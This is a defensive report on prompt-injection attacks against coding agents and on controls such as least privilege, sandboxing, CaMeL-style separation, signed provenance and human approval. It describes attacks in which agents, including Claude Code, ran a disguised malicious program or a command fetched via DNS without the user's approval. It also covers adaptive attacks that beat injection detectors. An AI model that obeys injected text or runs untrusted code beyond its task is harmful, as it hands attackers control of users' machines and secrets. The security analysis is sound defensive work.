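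The researchers took a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up locations, and added a malicious program that nothing in the library used. They also added a script that appeared to run well-known code-checking tools but also started the malicious program. They put the source code of a harmless security checker with a matching name next to the program, so that the program looked like a compiled version of that code. A short passage in the README recommended running the script to find security problems.

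The user asked only for a security test of the library. The agent read the README, inspected the script, compared the program with the harmless source code, concluded that it was safe and ran it. The attacker's code then ran on the user's machine, and the agent had not asked for the user's approval.

In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files did not belong to the real geopy, and Opus 4.8 noticed that the program did not match its supposed source code, but both still ran the program. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 whether the library contained prompt injections, neither found any.

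Milanov and Khlaaf say the attack worked "numerous times" but give no success rate. They designed it for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked on the other models without changes, which suggests it did not depend on a quirk of one model. They did not test Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. The README contained no obvious order, so an injection detector would probably have let it through. Claude Code did stop in a cruder case, where a real Java testing tool contained an explicit instruction for agents to delete code.

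The institute concludes that no agent able to run arbitrary code should read untrusted data. It argues that isolation is not enough because earlier versions of Claude Code's sandbox had flaws, but the demonstration did not try to escape from a sandbox. The demonstration better supports a narrower rule that agent B should only read code during a review and leave running it to a separate test. An automatic approval system is a weak substitute for that separation. Willison (2026) describes another case in which Claude Code's classifier let malware start and then blocked the agent's attempt to stop it.

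### A command that arrived only at run time

In June 2026, researchers at 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems, demonstrated an attack in which the harmful command was not in the repository. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes how a developer asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running.

Claude Code installed the project's package and tried to use it. The package stopped with an error and an instruction to run a setup step first, as many genuine packages do. Claude Code ran that step to fix the error. The setup script looked up a text record in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and ran the record's contents as a command. The attacker controlled the record, and the command gave them remote control of the developer's machine. The developer saw only a message that setup had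 finished.

Each of the usual checks covers only part of this attack. A scanner detects a script that makes a DNS lookup, a network monitor records an ordinary lookup, and the agent reads a documented setup step. The attacker can also change the command the lookup returns at any time without touching the repository, so a second scan of the same files would find nothing new.

No scanner can find the command in the repository, but one could flag the script because it openly runs whatever text it downloads. That check would also flag some legitimate installers. Hall and Engelbrecht therefore go too far in claiming that no scanner would ever catch the attack. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often an agent would fall for it, because no success rate was published.

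If the company tests the project with all network access blocked, the lookup returns nothing, the script skips the command and reports success, and the project appears safe. The test environment should therefore log every attempted connection, including DNS lookups, and fail the project if it tries to reach an unexpected address. The attacker could also leave the DNS record empty until the test is over, so the company should reject setup scripts that run downloaded text unless they first compare it with a fingerprint stored in the reviewed code.

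## Limiting what a reading agent can do

Each check in the scanning sequence misses some attacks. The example company should therefore assume that one of its agents will eventually obey an attacker's text, and limit what that agent could read, change or send when it does.

### Defences that rely on the model's judgement

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of injections, but a real attacker can rewrite the text after each failure. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences this way. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop users from talking a model out of its safety rules. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks.

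One of the 12 defenses, spotlighting, marks part of the prompt with special delimiters to help the model tell instructions from outside text. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Adapted attacks also beat three of the four injection detectors more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

Those attackers had large computing budgets and could see the detectors' confidence scores. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested a much weaker attacker, who had six rounds of rewriting and learned only how often each version worked. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. The rate was 54.2% when the user left the choice of action to outside text, for example by asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. It was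 17.3% when the user specified the action and its details. The company should therefore tell agent A what to change instead of asking it to do whatever an issue requests.

OpenAI responds that training can keep up if the attacks improve during training. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and several defending models against each other, so each side had to respond to the other's progress. OpenAI then used the attacker to help train GPT-5.6. In a separate test on unfamiliar scenarios, fewer than 4% of the attacker's attempts against GPT-5.6 succeeded. On attacks and types of task held back from training, the model's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%.

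Nasr and colleagues criticised training on fixed sets of attacks, so their results do not refute this newer method. However, Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved". They also assumed that an attacker could not change privileged files such as AGENTS.md, but the attack in NVIDIA's demonstration did so.

A stronger attacker can also make a resistant model look much weaker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 agents share notes while searching for successful injections in 100 scenarios. The table shows the share of scenarios in which no attack succeeded.

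| Model under attack | Attacker: Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Attacker: Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% | 1% |

The test conditions were severe. The Google DeepMind researchers had switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini, and their injections asked for harmless actions, which are harder for a model to recognise as an attack than a request to steal a password. They tested no GPT or Claude models, so the results do not contradict OpenAI's. They still conclude that developers should not rely only on training the model.

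Attackers who can keep trying also succeed more often. According to Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, reported in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would produce at least one success 99% of the time, so the model apparently resists some attacks consistently.

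An attacker can test attacks on a private copy of the agent and post only the one that worked, so limiting how many issues a stranger can open does not prevent repeated attempts.

### Least privilege and short-lived credentials

Under the principle of least privilege, each agent gets only the permissions its job requires. Agent A needs to read the repository, run tests and push to its own branch, but it does not need to merge changes or edit the CI workflows and instruction files. Agent B needs to read a proposed change and return a verdict, which doesn't require a shell.

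Agent C has too many permissions because it both reads untrusted logs and holds the release credential. The company should split the agent's work into two jobs, one where a model reads the logs and suggests a repair, and another where a fixed script publishes approved releases. The two jobs should not share a cache the way Cline's did.

Credentials should also expire quickly. The token used for the unauthorised Cline release still worked about a week after the maintainers tried to revoke it, whereas a 15-minute credential would have expired. A registry can issue such short-lived credentials without the company storing a permanent token. The CI service signs a statement naming the running workflow and its repository, and the registry checks the statement and returns a temporary credential. This does not stop an intruder whose code is already running in the publishing job, because that code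 can use the credential immediately.

Software that the agent cannot alter has to enforce these limits. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in GitHub Copilot that let injected text turn off command approval by changing a settings file. In older versions of Cursor, commands built into the shell, such as `export`, ran even when the list of permitted commands was empty. The company should therefore keep the settings outside the folders the agent can edit, and restrict the agent through the operating system as well as through a list of command names.

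### Isolation of files and the network

Agent A can work in a container, an isolated environment that holds a copy of the repository and none of the developer's other files. The company deletes the container after each task. If the agent runs malicious code, that code can damage the copy but cannot reach the developer's passwords, unless it exploits a flaw in the container software.

The container should have no network access except to the services the task requires, such as the company's private package registry. Stolen data can still leave through any permitted service. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that allows email, where an injected instruction can make the agent send a secret in an ordinary-looking message. Agent A could similarly put a secret in the code of a public pull request.

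Keeping secrets out of the container is more reliable. If agent A needs a private service, a small program outside the container can add the credential to permitted requests. The agent can still misuse the service through those requests, but it can't copy the credential and use it elsewhere.

### Separating reading from planning

Isolation limits the damage from a hijacked agent but still lets an attacker's text influence what the agent does inside the container. In the dual-LLM pattern, which *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) attributes to Simon Willison, a planning model reads the user's request, chooses actions and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A separate, quarantined model reads that text and can only return a value, such as a summary.

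CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this pattern. Its planning model turns the user's request into a short program, and an interpreter runs the program one step at a time. If a maintainer asks for a summary of issue 52 by email, the program might look like this:

```
issue = read_issue(52)
summary = ask_reader("Summarise this issue", issue)
send_email(maintainer, summary)
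```

If the issue contains an instruction to publish a new release, the quarantined model may follow it by writing "publish a new release" in the summary. But the model has no tool for publishing, and the program has no step that would do it, so the only effect is that the maintainer gets a bad summary.

The attacker could still misuse the steps in the program. Suppose the company asks for a public reply to the issue, based partly on its private security notes. An instruction in the issue could make the quarantined model copy the notes into the reply, which the program would then post. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes this kind of leak in a system that separates the two models but does not track data.

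CaMeL therefore labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. A value calculated from several others inherits their restrictions. The reply would inherit the "company only" label from the notes. Before posting it, the interpreter would check the label against a policy and, because the public may not read the reply, stop or ask the user. Similarly, if the program took an email recipient from the text of an issue, a policy could block the message because a stranger had chosen the address.

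Labels can miss information that leaks through a decision. For example, the program might post "yes" if the private notes mention a certain flaw and "no" otherwise. A system that labels only copied data would let either word through because neither came from the notes, but anyone who saw the answer would learn whether the notes mention the flaw. CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels anything that depends on such a decision. But according to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two other leaks, one of which used errors that an attacker could trigger.

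### What separation costs

The main test of CaMeL used AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with injected instructions. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that none of the injection attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Ma and colleagues later found CaMeL the most effective of ten defences overall, but it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of their five models.

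AgentDojo suits CaMeL because an agent can plan most of the benchmark's tasks in advance. Only 6 of the 97 tasks require a new plan along the way, as Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentDyn*. They built 60 tasks in which the agent has to respond to what it finds, a third of which involve managing GitHub repositories. These are the results for GPT-4o, except for those of Meta SecAlign, a separate model trained from Llama 3.3 to resist injections.

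| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 9.0% |

CaMeL also completed none of the tasks with three other models. GPT-4o is old, but a better model would not remove the main obstacle, since the whole program must be written before the agent has read anything. A coding agent normally decides what to do next based on the files it opens and the tests it runs.

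Progent checks each tool call against rules that a model can update during the task. DRIFT makes an initial plan and then has a model judge departures from it. With larger sets of tools, Progent's rules gradually blocked most of the useful tools.

Meta SecAlign seems to offer the best compromise in the table, but Li and colleagues tested it with a fixed attack. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to Meta SecAlign on AgentDojo, 96% succeeded.

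Designs that control actions from outside the model have had fewer tests of this kind. Narisetty and colleagues wrote an attack aimed at the model that updates Progent's rules. It succeeded in 2.6% of attempts, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack and 25.8% without Progent. The defence reduced task completion from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many model calls. These results are encouraging, but the evidence is weak because the test used one small, old model and one handwritten attack, and the researchers' company sells security tools based on the same approach.

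Some newer designs are meant to make separation less rigid. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the planning model writes loops and alternative branches in advance, so the program can respond to what appears on the screen. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the model that reads untrusted text keep its tools, but restricts later calls according to the labels on what it has read. *SPA* (2026) keeps labels attached to stored files, so text from a stranger remains restricted when an agent opens it in a later session. All three address problems for coding agents, but none has yet been shown to work on a large software project.

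The company can use strict separation for routine work that always follows the same steps, such as sorting issues. A quarantined model reads an issue and returns one of five permitted labels, and a script applies the label. An injected instruction could produce the wrong label but could not run a command.

Code review is harder to protect by limiting what the agent can do. Even if agent B has no tools and can return only "approve" or "reject", an attacker only needs to turn a "reject" into an "approve". If a script merges every approved change, separating the models does not stop the attacker's code from being merged.

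### Signed provenance

A stolen credential lets an attacker publish a package that the company never built. Signed provenance helps users detect such a package. The build service calculates a fingerprint of the finished package, a short value that changes if anyone alters the file. It records the fingerprint with the source commit and the workflow that built the package, then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it.

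Before installing the package, a user's software recalculates the fingerprint, checks the signature, and confirms that the record names the expected repository and workflow. The last step is essential because a stranger who registered an invented package name could publish a correctly signed record for it that names the stranger's own repository.

A signature shows who or what produced an artefact, not that the artefact is safe. If altered files enter the genuine publishing workflow through a cache, the result still gets a valid record. If agent A obeys an instruction in an issue and commits a backdoor, a signature on the commit correctly identifies agent A. The company can detect some tampering that happens during the build by rebuilding the release on a separate, clean machine and comparing fingerprints, provided the build always gives identical output. This comparison would not reveal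 a backdoor in the source code, because it would appear in both builds.

Many of the artefacts that agents read are unsigned. Liu and colleagues note that anyone with a Markdown file and a week-old GitHub account can publish an agent skill, without code signing or a security review.

### Checking who wrote a message

A stranger can forge an approval marker like those in the GitHub census. If agent B approves changes by commenting, the publishing script should therefore at least check with GitHub which account posted the comment. This check is enough only if no other agent or person can post from agent B's account.

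A stronger option is for the software around agent B to sign a record containing the repository, the pull request number, the fingerprint of the reviewed commit, the verdict and an expiry time. The publishing script then rejects the approval if anyone changes the code afterwards or copies the record to another pull request. The signing key must stay outside the model's context and tools, or injected text could make agent B reveal it.

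The record should have fixed fields and no free text, so an attacker can't hide instructions in it for the next agent. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes an existing defence, FAN, that similarly converts incoming messages into a restricted protocol.

Even when authentication stops an outsider from impersonating agent B, the outsider can still deceive agent B into signing a bad approval. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, therefore recommends treating one agent's output as untrusted input to the next, even when both agents belong to the same company.

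### When human approval helps

A person can refuse an action that every automatic control has allowed. That works only if the person has time to examine the request and enough information to judge it.

Suppose agent A asks a developer for permission 40 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful. The developer will see a harmful request about once in 250 working days, after approving roughly 10,000 harmless ones. By then, the developer has probably stopped reading requests closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. If the company instead lets the agent work freely in its container and requires it to ask only before merging or publishing, there may be two requests a day. The harmful one is then among about 500, and the developer can spend several minutes on each.

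These numbers are only an illustration. Narisetty and colleagues warn that asking users to endorse actions produces approval fatigue, but they do not measure it. They point out that CaMeL also asks the user when untrusted text has to influence an important action, so a design meant to avoid relying on judgement may still depend on the judgement of a tired user.

Frequent requests for confirmation also slow the work. In experiments by Li and colleagues, agents stopped to ask so often that the researchers told them to finish without confirmation. Developers who have the same problem may turn on automatic approval, which removes the protection.

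The content of an approval request matters as much as its frequency. Software that the agent does not control should produce the approval screen, which should show the exact changed files and where any data will be sent. OWASP warns that reviewers focus on the change they requested and overlook edits elsewhere, such as in a lock file or a CI workflow. It recommends flagging those files automatically and requiring a designated reviewer for them.

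### The controls in the example pipeline

No control closes all four routes by which agent A's module can cause harm.

| Control | Execution | Obedience | Imitation | Training | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege, short-lived credentials | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | No effect | No effect | More jobs and accounts to maintain |
| Isolated files and network | Limits the damage until the code leaves the container | Limits the damage, but changed files still leave | No effect | No effect | Some tasks wait for network access |
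| Separate models with data labels | Little effect on code already in the project | Closes the route for planned actions if the policies are right | No effect | No effect | More tokens, and many open-ended tasks fail |
| Signed provenance | Stops packages from an unexpected builder | No effect | No effect | Helps trace a file's source | Setting up and checking signatures |
| Authenticated messages | No effect | Stops forged messages, not deceived agents | No effect | No effect | Managing keys and accounts |
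| Human approval | Stops what the reviewer recognises | Stops what the reviewer recognises | Stops flaws the reviewer recognises | Can exclude a suspicious source | Waiting time and fatigue |

The company should begin with permissions and isolation, because they work whether an agent obeyed an instruction, ran a malicious package or made a mistake. They also leave agent A free to explore the project, whereas CaMeL would restrict it. A container adds setup work, but it can reduce the number of approvals the agent needs.

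Restricting Agent A's access does not stop it from copying flaws in the code it reads, because copying requires no unusual permission. It can do so even inside a perfectly isolated container, so the company still needs exploit tests and reviews.

The module can still affect a model that another developer trains on the published code, because none of the company's permissions apply to that model. A provenance record can help that developer find and remove the module before training.
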